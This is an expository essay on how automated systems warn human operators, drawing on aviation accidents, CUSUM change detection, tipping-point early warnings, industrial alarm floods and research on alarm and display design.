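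The investigators' explanation involves both the pilots and the airline. The pilots may have been too busy to absorb what they saw and heard. Savarese (2026), in *Brazil probe shows severe icing contributed to 2024 plane crash*, reported that routine radio calls and administrative tasks had distracted them during the icing warnings. On the aircraft's previous flight, the same crew had also received both the "degraded performance" alert and the more urgent warning to increase speed without crashing, and had not recorded the problem in the logbook, according to Último Segundo's *Falhas de manutenção e pilotagem derrubaram avião em Vinhedo* (2026). The lead investigator added that ATR pilots tend to play down losses of speed.

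The Voepass pilots received the alert and carried on. The FAA's commenter had feared a different failure, in which pilots stop watching because they trust an alert to warn them.

The Voepass accident shows that two minutes' notice is not enough by itself, but one accident can't settle how well such warnings work in general. When a crew hear an alert, adjust the rudder or leave the ice, and land normally, there is usually no investigation, so accident reports leave out nearly all the alerts that worked. The China Airlines captain might also have responded differently from the Voepass crew, because the alert would have been new to him.

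Two of the investigators' recommendations after the crash concerned the alerts. According to UKFSC's *ATR 72 Loss of Control in Flight*, they asked the European regulator to revise the "degraded performance" procedure so that crews recover their speed earlier and more decisively in ice. They also asked for a review of how the cockpit prioritises icing alerts and warnings.

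## How early a detector can warn without too many false alarms

The FAA left manufacturers to choose the threshold for the autopilot alert. An alarm that responds to every small movement of the control wheel will sound constantly in turbulence, but waiting for more evidence delays the warning. Statisticians have calculated how much of that delay is unavoidable. This unavoidable delay accounts for some of the lateness that critics of automation complain about, though less than one might expect.

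### Adding up weak evidence

*Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) sets out the standard problem. A detector receives a series of noisy readings. The readings follow one probability distribution, f0, until some unknown moment, and another, f1, from then on. After each reading, the detector either raises the alarm or waits for the next reading. An alarm before the change is a false alarm. The designer wants a short delay between the change and the alarm, and a large γ, the average number of readings between false alarms.

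The oldest method is Walter Shewhart's control chart, from factory quality control, which raises an alarm when a single reading falls outside fixed limits. It ignores earlier readings, so it is poor at catching small shifts that persist. Suppose the noise is Gaussian (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, and a fault raises the average reading by 1. To get only one false alarm per million readings, the designer has to set the limit 4.75 standard deviations above the healthy average. After the fault begins, only about one reading in 11,500 exceeds that limit, so the alarm takes about 11,500 readings on average.

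In 1954 the Cambridge statistician E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence from successive readings instead. His procedure, CUSUM (for "cumulative sum"), has four steps:

1. Start a running total W at zero.
2. For each new reading x, calculate ln(f1(x)/f0(x)), the log-likelihood ratio. It is positive if the reading is more probable with the fault than without it, and negative if it is less probable.
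3. Add this number to W. If W falls below zero, set it back to zero.
4. Raise the alarm when W reaches a threshold b.

For a shift of δ standard deviations in Gaussian noise, the number to add is δx − δ²/2. With δ = 1 that is x − 0.5. Here is a short made-up run in which the fault begins at the fifth reading:

| Reading | x | x − 0.5 | W |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −1.3 | 0 |
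| 3 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | −0.2 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| 7 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 2.2 |
| 9 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 3.3 |

None of these readings is remarkable on its own, since healthy noise exceeds even the highest, 1.9, about 3% of the time. But with a threshold of 3, the alarm sounds at the ninth reading because four of the five faulty readings pushed the total up. In practice, a threshold that low would give far too many false alarms. Limiting them to one per million readings requires a threshold b of about 12. Without the reset to zero, W would keep falling during a long healthy period and would have to climb all the way back before it could trigger an alarm.

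### The delay that no design removes

While the system is healthy, W tends to fall. After the change it rises by an average of D per reading, where D is the average log-likelihood ratio of a faulty reading. Statisticians call D the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it measures how much information each reading carries about the change. W therefore needs roughly b/D readings to reach the threshold. A false alarm requires a long run of misleading readings, which becomes exponentially less likely as b rises. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) gives the average time to a false alarm as proportional to e^b. To get γ readings between false alarms, a designer has to set b at about ln γ, so the delay is

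delay ≈ ln(γ)/D

In 1971 Gary Lorden proved that when false alarms are rare, no other procedure can do noticeably better than CUSUM. He compared procedures by their worst-case average delay, which is the average delay when the change comes at the worst moment and after the earlier readings that make it hardest to detect. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of Lorden's work, credits him with the first theory of this kind. George Moustakides later showed that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure, even when false alarms are not rare. Researchers still start from Lorden's problem, for example in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026).

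For a shift in the average of Gaussian noise, D = δ²/2. With γ at one million readings, ln γ is 13.8, which gives these delays:

| Shift δ | D | Delay with CUSUM | Delay with a single-reading alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 110 readings | 95,000 readings |
| 1 | 0.5 | 28 readings | 11,500 readings |
| 2 | 2 | 7 readings | 340 readings |

The CUSUM figures are approximate because the formula keeps only the largest term. A finer approximation gives about 86, 24 and 7. When Veeravalli and Banerjee simulated a related procedure for a shift of one standard deviation, the theoretical delays were also too long, by about three readings.

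A designer could avoid much of the delay in the last column by using a better procedure with the same sensor. The CUSUM delay can be shortened only by accepting more false alarms or getting more information about the fault, for example from a quieter sensor. Taking readings more often helps only if each one has independent noise, so a thousand readings during a single gust of wind provide little more information than one.

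A detector's delay grows much faster as faults get smaller than as false alarms get rarer. Going from one false alarm per thousand readings to one per million only doubles the delay, while halving the size of the shift in the readings quadruples it. Veeravalli and Banerjee plot a shift of 0.1 standard deviations, too small to see in the raw readings. Their procedure needed about 500 readings to detect it, even with a threshold that allowed up to a one-in-five chance of a false alarm. By Lorden's formula, with one false alarm per million readings, the delay would be about 2,800 readings.

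How much this delay matters depends on how fast the readings come. At ten independent readings a second, 28 readings take less than three seconds, which is negligible for an airliner at cruising height but longer than the one or two seconds that Norman gave a car driver. On the China Airlines flight, if light turbulence moved the control wheel by a degree or two, a detector would have picked out a wheel held 10° to the left within a couple of readings. Noise therefore explains almost none of the lack of warning in that cockpit.

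### Faults that grow, and faults that a controller cancels

The table assumes that a fault arrives at full size and stays there. If it grows by r standard deviations per reading, the information accumulated after k readings is about r²k³/6. It reaches ln γ after

k ≈ (6 ln γ / r²)^(1/3)

With γ still at a million, a fault that grows by 0.01 standard deviations per reading takes about 94 readings to detect, when it has reached 0.94 standard deviations. A fault that grows ten times more slowly takes about 436 readings to detect, when it has reached only 0.44. If harm begins at 5 standard deviations, the lead time is about 400 readings for the faster fault and about 4,500 for the slower one.

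A small fault that grows slowly is the hardest to report soon after it begins, but if it has to become large to do harm, there is also more time to act. The bad cases are faults that do damage while still small, or that stay small for a long time and then grow suddenly.

A controller can make a fault much harder to detect by correcting the error it causes. According to *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (2021), a detector performs well only if the total information about the change grows fast enough, for example faster than the logarithm of the number of readings. Once an autopilot has cancelled the effect of a steady fault, the error returns to zero and provides no more information. If W hasn't reached its threshold by then, it falls back towards zero, and waiting longer won't help. The control effort stays displaced for as long as the fault lasts, so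 every reading of it adds evidence. A detector that monitors only the error may therefore miss a steady fault, which is another reason to base the alarm on the control effort.

CUSUM also requires the designer to describe the fault in advance. If it is set up for a shift of 1 and the real shift is 0.25, each reading adds −0.25 on average, so W tends to fall despite the fault. The alarm then comes after several thousand readings, compared with about 440 if CUSUM is set up for the smaller shift. Some versions handle changes that designers can only partly describe, but no detector can be the fastest for every possible fault.

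### Why most alarms about a rare fault are false

Even if a detector has a low false-alarm rate, most of its alarms can be false. Suppose a fault is present in 1 of every 10,000 hours, and a detector catches 99% of the faulty hours and sounds falsely in 0.1% of the healthy ones. In a million hours, it catches 99 of the 100 faulty hours and sounds falsely in about 1,000 of the 999,900 healthy ones. Only 99 of the roughly 1,100 alarms, or about 9%, are true.

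*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) argues that only a small proportion of a collision-warning system's alarms would be true, even if the system were sensitive and seldom gave false alarms, because collisions are so rare. Radars had become cheap and reliable, and detection algorithms had become accurate for certain crash types, such as rear-end collisions, but perfect detection was still out of reach. Experience with other technologies had already shown that drivers dislike false warnings.

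Catching more faults barely raises the share of alarms that are true. Even if a detector caught all 100 faulty hours, only 9.1% of its alarms would be true. Cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth makes about half the alarms true, and cutting it to a hundredth makes 91% of them true. By Lorden's formula, each tenfold cut delays the alarm by another 2.3/D readings. That is about one reading for a shift of 2, five for a shift of 1 and 18 for a shift of 0.5, but 460 for a shift of 0.1. A designer can therefore have alarms that are both prompt and mostly true when a fault stands out from the noise, but has to give up one or the other when the fault is faint.

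It also helps to switch the detector on only when the fault is more likely. If the fault is present in 1 of every 100 hours of flight through cold cloud, 91% of the original detector's alarms there would be true. Another option is to require two detectors to agree. If their errors were independent, 99% of the joint alarms would be true, but errors are seldom independent, because the same gust of wind can trigger a false alarm in both.

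### Slowing down before a tipping point

Norman thought it would be easy to build a monitor for a known fault but hard to build one for the next, slightly different anomaly. CUSUM is the easy kind, because the designer has to supply f1, the distribution of the data after the fault. Over the past two decades, ecologists and climate scientists have looked for warning signs that don't require a description of what is going wrong.

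Their theory concerns tipping points, where a system's present state stops being stable and a small further change sends it abruptly into another state, as when a clear lake fills with algae. A system nearing a tipping point is like a ball in a bowl that is slowly becoming shallower. The ball still sits at the bottom, so its position gives little warning, but it takes longer to roll back after each push. Researchers call this critical slowing down. In a system that random disturbances keep pushing, it raises autocorrelation, meaning that each measurement resembles the one before it more closely, and it raises variance, because disturbances accumulate before they can fade.

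Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, give the formulas for the simplest case. Let m be the distance left to the tipping point, and let the state x change at the rate

x' = m − x² + noise

While m is positive, the system settles near √m. Small disturbances die away at the rate 2√m, so the return time is 1/(2√m), and the variance is proportional to 1/√m. When m reaches zero, the resting point disappears.

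| Distance left, m | Return time | Variance compared with m = 1 | Autocorrelation, one time unit apart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 2 | 0.37 |
| 0.04 | 2.5 | 5 | 0.67 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 10 | 0.82 |

These formulas contain no biology or engineering, so the idea appeals to people in many fields. But the table also shows a weakness, which is that the variance has only doubled when three quarters of the distance is gone, and most of the rise comes near the end.

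Measuring that rise also takes time. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, a study of the ocean currents that carry warm water north, calculates how long a record researchers need. At the point where 50 years of data are just enough to detect a higher variance, detecting a higher autocorrelation takes about 75 years. Nearer the tipping point, a random fluctuation can be expected to tip the system in less than 50 years.

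Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen found a further difficulty when the sensor also picks up harmless fluctuations. Suppose researchers count a 50% rise in variance as a warning. With a clean measurement, the warning comes when 44% of the distance to the tipping point is left. If nine tenths of the initial variance comes from something unrelated, the warning comes when less than 3% is left, so the lack of a warning is weak evidence of safety. Anyone who treats the mixed measurement as clean will also think the system is further from tipping than it is.

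### A lake that recovered after the warning

The best evidence for early warning comes from experiments on whole lakes, which Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011) pioneered in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*. In a later experiment, Michael Pace of the University of Virginia and his colleagues gradually added nutrients to a lake in Michigan, as farm runoff might. They decided beforehand which statistical warnings would make them stop. The system gave its warnings more than two weeks before a bloom, Samarrai (2017) reported for the university in *Scientists Develop Early-Warning System for Toxic Algae Blooms*. The team stopped adding nutrients, and the algae soon fell to about the level of a nearby lake that had received none. A third lake, which the team kept enriching, had a large bloom.

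This is stronger evidence than a warning found in old records, because the researchers acted on the signal and had other lakes for comparison, but it is only one rescue. *Early warnings of cyanobacterial blooms in lakes* (Wilkinson, Carpenter and colleagues, 2017) describes six whole-lake experiments, five of which had blooms. The researchers used quickest detection, the same family of methods as CUSUM, to decide when a lake's variance and autocorrelation had departed from those of an untouched lake. In the journal version, *Early warning signals precede cyanobacterial blooms in multiple whole‐lake experiments*, at least one indicator gave a warning before every bloom, between 1 and 57 days ahead, though a day's notice is not much use for a lake. The experimenters also knew what was pushing the lakes towards a bloom and could stop it, which most lake managers can't.

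### Collapse without the signs, and the signs without collapse

Critical slowing down occurs only when something weakens the system gradually. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) lists three kinds of collapse that can come without it: a random fluctuation throws the system out of a state that is still stable, conditions change faster than the system can follow, or a sudden shock hits it. In some models the system recovers faster as the transition approaches, so variance and autocorrelation fall. Someone who doesn't know which kind of system they are watching therefore can't be sure whether to worry about a rise or a fall. The signs of critical slowing down can also appear before harmless, gradual transitions.

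Early warning signals have a poor record outside experiments. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, examined decades of plankton counts from nine lakes. They treated plant and animal plankton separately, which gave 18 cases, and the data fit a true tipping point in only four. Most indicators predicted no better than chance. The best method combined several species and was right about 59% of the time on monthly data and 71% on yearly data, with wide uncertainty.

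O'Brien and colleagues also tested EWSNet, a machine-learning model trained to recognise approaching transitions. One version caught 92% of the transitions in monthly data but correctly identified only 20% of the series without one. Their data contained 44 series that were heading for a transition and 242 that were not, so at those rates only about one warning in six would be true. With the training data scaled differently, the model correctly identified 77% of the series without a transition but caught only 12% of the transitions.

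Dakos and colleagues are more positive. In *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*, they found that most early warnings in the case studies they reviewed had performed well. But researchers often choose cases because a collapse happened, and *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) explains why that is misleading. Some stable systems collapse by chance, when a random fluctuation carries them too far. The fluctuation raises the variance and autocorrelation just before the crash, so researchers who search past collapses will find the warning signs even where nothing had weakened the system. They can learn how often the signs are false only by comparing these cases with systems that did not collapse. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) found that common indicators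 could have severe error rates even with such a comparison and under favourable assumptions.

In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) made that comparison with ten honeybee colonies in northern Italy. Five had a heavy mite infestation and collapsed, and five received treatment and survived. Sensors recorded the temperature inside each hive every 20 minutes. Variance and autocorrelation often rose before a collapse, as expected in theory, but they also rose in surviving hives. The researchers scored each indicator by the chance that it would rank a collapsing hive as more endangered than a surviving one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Variance scored 0.32 on daily averages and 0.53 on the full data, and autocorrelation scored 0.48 and 0.38. A falling average temperature did better, at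 0.57 and 0.66. But at the threshold that best separated the two groups in the full data, the temperature alarm eventually sounded in all ten hives.

Ten hives are too few for precise scores, but the simulations gave similar results. In a standard model of a colony, the statistical signs appeared before collapse, but only after about 1,600 days of data, and mites can destroy a colony within one or two years. A year of data gave no reliable signs, however often the simulated sensor took a reading.

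In *Ecosystem metabolism as an early warning indicator of lake algal blooms*, Tassone, Foster and colleagues (2026) estimated how much oxygen organisms produced and used in eight American lakes, and looked for early-warning statistics in those estimates. They detected 86% of blooms, but the main warning signs were again quantities that sensors measure directly, in this case water temperature and chlorophyll. A designer who can measure the quantity that is running out, such as an autopilot's remaining authority, should probably base the alarm on that measurement first and use the general statistics as a supplement.

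## How a warning is put to people: alarms, graded warnings and continuous displays

Once a detector has picked up a fault, someone still has to learn of it and understand it. Usually, each measured quantity has its own alarm. When the pressure in a vessel passes a set limit, for example, a light flashes and a horn sounds until the operator acknowledges the alarm. Norman criticised this kind of single-threshold alarm, which sounds regardless of the other instruments' readings.

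Separate alarms for each quantity become hard to interpret when something serious happens, because one fault usually disturbs many quantities. If a pump stops, the flow drops, the tank upstream fills, the tank downstream empties and several temperatures drift. Each of these quantities may cross its limit and set off an alarm, so ten alarms can come from ten faults or from just one. Bainbridge thought operators needed alarms, since nobody can quickly find the right part of a plant with many control loops unaided. But she also wanted some automatic analysis of the alarms, and warned that a proliferation of flashing red lights would confuse operators.

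### Three Mile Island and Milford Haven

Early on 28 March 1979, at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened to lower it but then stuck open. Cooling water escaped through the valve for more than two hours, and part of the core melted.

The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. One operator told the commission, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel." The printer that logged the alarms fell more than two and a half hours behind and jammed at one point.

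The panel had been a poor guide before the accident too. A shift supervisor testified that there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit in the control room, so a lit alarm did not mean that anything had changed. The temperature in the pipe beyond the relief valve could have revealed the leak during the accident, but it had already read high for weeks because a valve was leaking slightly. The panel light for the relief valve showed only that the valve had received the command to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut.

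Fifteen years later, on 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. The operators kept part of the plant running for about five hours, until some 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's workplace-safety regulator, lists a shut valve that the control system showed as open, screens that gave no overview of the process, and so many alarms that the operators responded less effectively.

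The regulator's information sheet *Better Alarm Handling* reports that in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. If together they could deal with one alarm a minute, they would have handled 11 and had 264 waiting, more than four hours' work. The system classed most of its alarms as high priority, so the operators could not use the priority label to find the ones that mattered.

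The control rooms at both plants were full of signals, unlike a cockpit in which the autopilot silently masks a fault. Even so, the operators were little better informed than the China Airlines captain. An alarm flood, which is more alarms in a short time than operators can read and act on, can hide a fault as effectively as silence.

### Limits on alarm rates, and how plants compare

Five years after the Milford Haven explosion, the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), an industry body, published a guide to alarm systems known as EEMUA 191. Operations Engineer's *EEMUA releases guidance on industrial alarm systems* (2024) describes it as the globally accepted guide to good practice. The current, fourth edition is EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024). The main American standard is ISA-18.2, which the International Society of Automation (ISA) first published in 2009. The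 current version is ISA's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016), and ISA has begun work on a third version.

Both documents define an alarm narrowly. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, draws on them to define it as a signal of a problem that requires the operator to act. A message that a pump has started as planned therefore shouldn't be an alarm. An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

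The limits for normal operation are much lower. About six new alarms an hour for each operator is very likely to be acceptable, and 12 an hour is the most an operator can manage over the long term. ISA-18.2 also recommends that a plant spend less than 1% of its time in an alarm flood, and that only about 5% of its alarms have the highest priority.

Emerson, a maker of control systems, points out that an average alarm rate can hide a flood. An operator who receives 144 alarms in a 12-hour shift is exactly at the limit of 12 an hour. That is tolerable if one arrives every five minutes, but if they all arrive in the same half hour, the operator gets almost five a minute. The standards therefore limit the time spent in flood as well as the average rate.

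Many plants have been nowhere near these limits. Izadi, Shah and colleagues (2009), in *An Introduction to Alarm Analysis and Design*, reproduced a comparison of several industries with the EEMUA guidance:

| Measure | EEMUA guidance | Oil and gas | Petrochemicals | Power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alarms per day | 144 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Most alarms in ten minutes | 10 | 220 | 180 | 350 |
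| Alarms standing at any time | 9 | 50 | 100 | 65 |

The peaks are close to the rate at Milford Haven, about 250 alarms in ten minutes. These figures are old, and companies tend to measure their alarms when they already suspect a problem, so the typical plant may have been better. But the trade magazine Chemical Engineering also describes more than a thousand alarms a day as common in chemical plants.

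The limits have less evidence behind them than their precision suggests. Chemical Engineering notes that researchers still need to study operators' performance to validate them, and advises plants to survey their operators and review their past alarm floods. Ten alarms in ten minutes may be manageable for a short time if each is simple, but a single alarm that requires a diagnosis could take the whole ten minutes.

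A plant can remove many alarms without losing any information. Engineers can delete those that require no action, and they can suppress the low-flow alarm on a pump that operators have switched off. They can also stop an alarm from "chattering", or switching on and off as a noisy reading hovers around its limit. They do this with a deadband, a gap between the level at which the alarm sounds and the lower level at which it resets. These changes don't help with an alarm that is well designed but usually false.

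### What false alarms do to people

Most alarms about a rare fault are false even when the detector is good, as the base-rate calculation showed. People who live with such an alarm learn how often it is right. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) reports two experiments in which alarms of known reliability interrupted participants during a demanding main task. About 90% of participants matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true. If half the alarms were true, they responded to about half. The rest responded to all of the alarms or to none.

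Matching is a poor strategy if the participants can't tell which alarms are true. If a quarter of the alarms are true and someone answers a quarter of them at random, they will, on average, miss three quarters of the faults, and three quarters of the alarms they answer will be false. Ignoring an alarm that is usually wrong may be reasonable when a missed fault does little harm, but it is much harder to defend in a refinery, where a missed fault can do serious harm.

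A detector that misses faults also does damage, but possibly less than one that gives false alarms. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students track a moving target while monitoring a system with an automatic aid. Compliance meant acting when the aid gave an alarm, and reliance meant leaving the system alone when the aid was quiet. An aid that missed faults seemed to reduce only reliance, while one prone to false alarms reduced both and hurt overall performance more.

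Students in a laboratory have little at stake, and the effect doesn't always appear among professionals. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked for it in recordings from five American air traffic control centres. Nearly half of about 500 alerts of a possible collision were false. Controllers at the centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no sign that they ignored true alerts or responded more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

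The controllers could do this because they were already watching the aircraft on radar. They could check each alert against what they saw there, and often didn't need the alert. The operators at Milford Haven had only screens that gave no overview. False alarms probably do the most harm to people who have no other evidence, and most supervisors of a machine that compensates silently are in that position.

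### Grading a warning by its probability

An ordinary alarm sounds the same whether the detector estimates a 51% or a 99% chance of a fault. *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz, 1988) proposed a monitoring system that estimates how likely a fault is and grades its warning accordingly. Norman cited the paper in arguing against single-threshold alarms.

Their participants did two tasks at once. The main one was tracking. In the other, they looked at four displayed numbers and decided whether these came from a "signal" or a "no-signal" condition, as an operator might decide whether a set of readings indicates a fault. A simulated monitoring system gave its own estimate through colours or a synthetic voice. The researchers found that such a monitor could improve performance on both tasks. The graded warnings helped participants divide their attention and make better decisions,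 without necessarily adding to their load.

Later experiments have produced conflicting results on how much the grades themselves contribute. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated with a Cockpit Display of Traffic Information* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), student pilots did a tracking task that resembled flying while they watched for conflicts with other aircraft. An alert with three levels was no better than one with two.

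In *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014), participants trusted a likelihood alarm more than a plain one, complied with it more, and did better at both of their tasks. Some participants could also check alarms against the underlying data. Checking improved how they handled both kinds of alarm, but it hurt their other task only with the plain alarm, presumably because the likelihood alarm let them check just the doubtful cases.

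The arithmetic suggests one reason for caution. The detector in the base-rate example gave 99 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones in a million hours. Suppose a stricter threshold on the same detector would catch 80 of the 100 faults and give only 10 false alarms. A designer could call an alarm "likely" if it passes the stricter threshold and "possible" if it passes only the original one:

| Grade | True alarms | False alarms | Share that are true |
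| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Likely | 80 | 10 | 89% |
| Possible | 19 | 990 | 2% |

The "likely" alarms now warrant an immediate response. But only 2% of the "possible" alarms are real, compared with 9% for the single alarm, and operators who learn to ignore them will miss 19 faults. For a growing fault, the lower-grade warning is also the earlier one. The Voepass crew received the mild "cruise speed low" warning eight times. Operators of a graded system therefore need a quick response to the lower grade, such as glancing at one particular instrument.

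### Air France 447

A warning can be accurate, prompt and impossible to miss but still leave out what the crew need to know. On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. The flight computers detected that the measured speeds disagreed. The autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05, the automatic thrust disconnected soon afterwards, and the flight controls switched to a mode with less protection against a stall. The aircraft hit the ocean 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

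A sound and a message alerted the crew that the autopilot was off. According to the *Final Report* (2012) of the BEA, the French air accident investigator, no message showed that the computers had rejected the airspeeds, although this had caused everything else. The BEA listed the lack of a clear display of the airspeed disagreement as one factor in the crew's failure to respond correctly. The pilots had to work out the cause from its consequences, much as the operators did at Three Mile Island.

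The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. A stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. It stopped while the aircraft was still stalled, because the measured speed was so low that the computers treated it as invalid. When the pilot later correctly lowered the nose, the speed became valid again and the warning came back, which could make lowering the nose seem like a mistake to the pilots.

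A message about the airspeeds might not have saved the aircraft. Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the other pilot remarked that they had lost the speeds, so the crew had at least part of the explanation, but they never began the procedure for unreliable airspeed. All the displayed speeds had recovered after about a minute. Still, that pilot had to infer the problem while other messages were appearing, and a message that gave both the fault and the procedure would have been easier to act on. The BEA recommended that regulators study a dedicated warning for when the computers' monitoring detects a problem of this kind.

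The "bark before bite" alert would not have helped here, because the probes iced over too suddenly for the autopilot to spend long near its limit. When a fault is sudden, the designer can't give pilots more warning, but can at least show them why the autopilot disconnected. The computers already had that information, so showing it would have required no new sensor and no general understanding of the aircraft.

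### Showing how close the automation is to its limit

A continuous display is present before anything goes wrong, so people can watch a trend develop, whereas an alarm alerts them only once the trend crosses a threshold. The control wheel in the fuel-leak incident was a poor continuous display. After the 727 simulator replay, in which the second officer again failed to notice the wheel's position, Norman and his colleagues concluded that this position was not a very salient cue. Normal cockpit activity had drawn attention away from it.

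Seppelt and Lee (2007) designed one for cars in *Making Adaptive Cruise Control (ACC) Limits Visible*. Adaptive cruise control uses a sensor to keep a set gap from the car ahead, but it can brake only so hard. Their graphic combined three quantities into a shape that changed with the state of the system:

- time headway, which is the gap divided by the driver's own speed
- time to collision, which is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing
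- the closing speed itself

Time to collision and required braking can show that a cruise control has reached its limit when headway does not. A car travelling at 30 metres per second, 45 metres behind another, has a headway of 1.5 seconds. If the car ahead is travelling at a steady speed v metres per second slower, the follower must brake at v²/(2 × 45) metres per second squared or more to avoid hitting it. With v = 5, the time to collision is 9 seconds and braking at 0.3 metres per second squared is enough. With v = 20, the time to collision is 2.25 seconds and the car must brake at 4.4 metres per second squared. A cruise control that can brake at no more than 3 metres per second squared can't prevent the collision by itself. The gap and headway are the same in both cases, so a driver who sees only the gap can't tell them apart.

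Seppelt and Lee tested the display in a driving simulator, with and without the cruise control. In heavy traffic, the car ahead sometimes braked harder than the cruise control could match. Drivers with the display braked faster and more consistently, kept a safe distance and had no collisions. They also switched off the cruise control in advance when the traffic didn't suit it. Seppelt and Lee concluded that informing drivers may work better than warning them.

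Other displays show the machine's confidence instead of physical quantities. Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013), in *Presenting System Uncertainty in Automotive UIs for Supporting Trust Calibration in Autonomous Driving*, put 59 Swedish drivers in a simulated self-driving car in snow. One group had a continuous display of how able the car was to drive itself. On average, these drivers took control faster when they needed to, although they spent more time looking away from the road and trusted the car less than the other group did. It seems that drivers with such a display can safely look away, as long as the display is accurate.

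*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) reports the experiment closest to Norman's concern. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a motion simulator, with a computer aid that helped them detect icing and choose a response. Half the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw its confidence in each case, continually updated. The second group had significantly fewer stalls and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. This is good evidence that trained people can use a reflective judgement, and it came from a task much like the one the Voepass crew failed to handle.

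But the judgement has to be right. An earlier icing study, *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001), compared aids that described the ice with aids that told the pilot what to do. Both kinds helped the 27 pilots when the information was accurate. When it was inaccurate, pilots did worse than with no aid. Inaccurate commands did more harm than inaccurate descriptions, since a pilot who is told there is ice on the tail can still compare that with the feel of the aircraft.

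*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2024) reviews experiments on displays that show what an automatic system is doing and why. The review found a promising trend towards better awareness and performance, without extra mental workload. This partly addresses the concern that giving operators more information adds to their work.

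Bainbridge argued in 1983 that operators will not watch a screen if the automatic control hardly ever fails, and that if a computer can calculate the right values, it can also do the watching and sound an alarm. A continuous display doesn't answer this objection. In the simulator studies, trouble came often enough to make checking the display worthwhile. A real driver might go for months without any, so the results may overstate how much people would use such a display in their second year of owning the car.

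### Commentary that people can leave in the background

Norman wanted machines to give people continual feedback, like the conversation within a good crew, but admitted that attempts at the time tended to "irritate as much as they inform". He thought the amount and form of feedback should adapt to the people and the problem.

People once got continual feedback from machinery. Norman cited Shoshana Zuboff's account of a paper mill whose operators used to walk the floor, where they could smell, hear and feel the process. They got constant information this way, most of which they could ignore until it changed. Automation moved them into a glass control room above the floor.

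Some continuous displays use sound. The pulse oximeter, which clips onto a patient's finger during an operation, beeps with each heartbeat, and the pitch falls as the oxygen in the blood falls. The anaesthetist hears it all day without having to attend to it. Watson and Sanderson (2004) extended the idea to breathing in *Sonification Supports Eyes-Free Respiratory Monitoring and Task Time-Sharing*. In their final experiment, anaesthetists who heard the sounds stayed well aware of a simulated patient's condition and did their other tasks better than when they had to watch a screen.

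Peripheral vision can serve the same purpose. In *Peripheral Visual Feedback*, Nikolic and Sarter (2001) tested ways to tell pilots that a cockpit system had changed its state without a command from them. The existing indicator was small, and pilots had to look at it directly. With two displays designed for peripheral vision, pilots detected more changes and responded faster, and the displays interfered no more with their other visual tasks than the existing indicator did.

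So a running commentary can inform people without irritating them, at least when it is a background signal and the change is quick enough to notice. The fuel leak was slow, so a tone that rose with the angle of the control wheel might have changed too gradually for the crew to notice, just as they missed the wheel's movement. A first officer's spoken remark avoids this problem because it draws attention at a distinct moment, even when the change is gradual.

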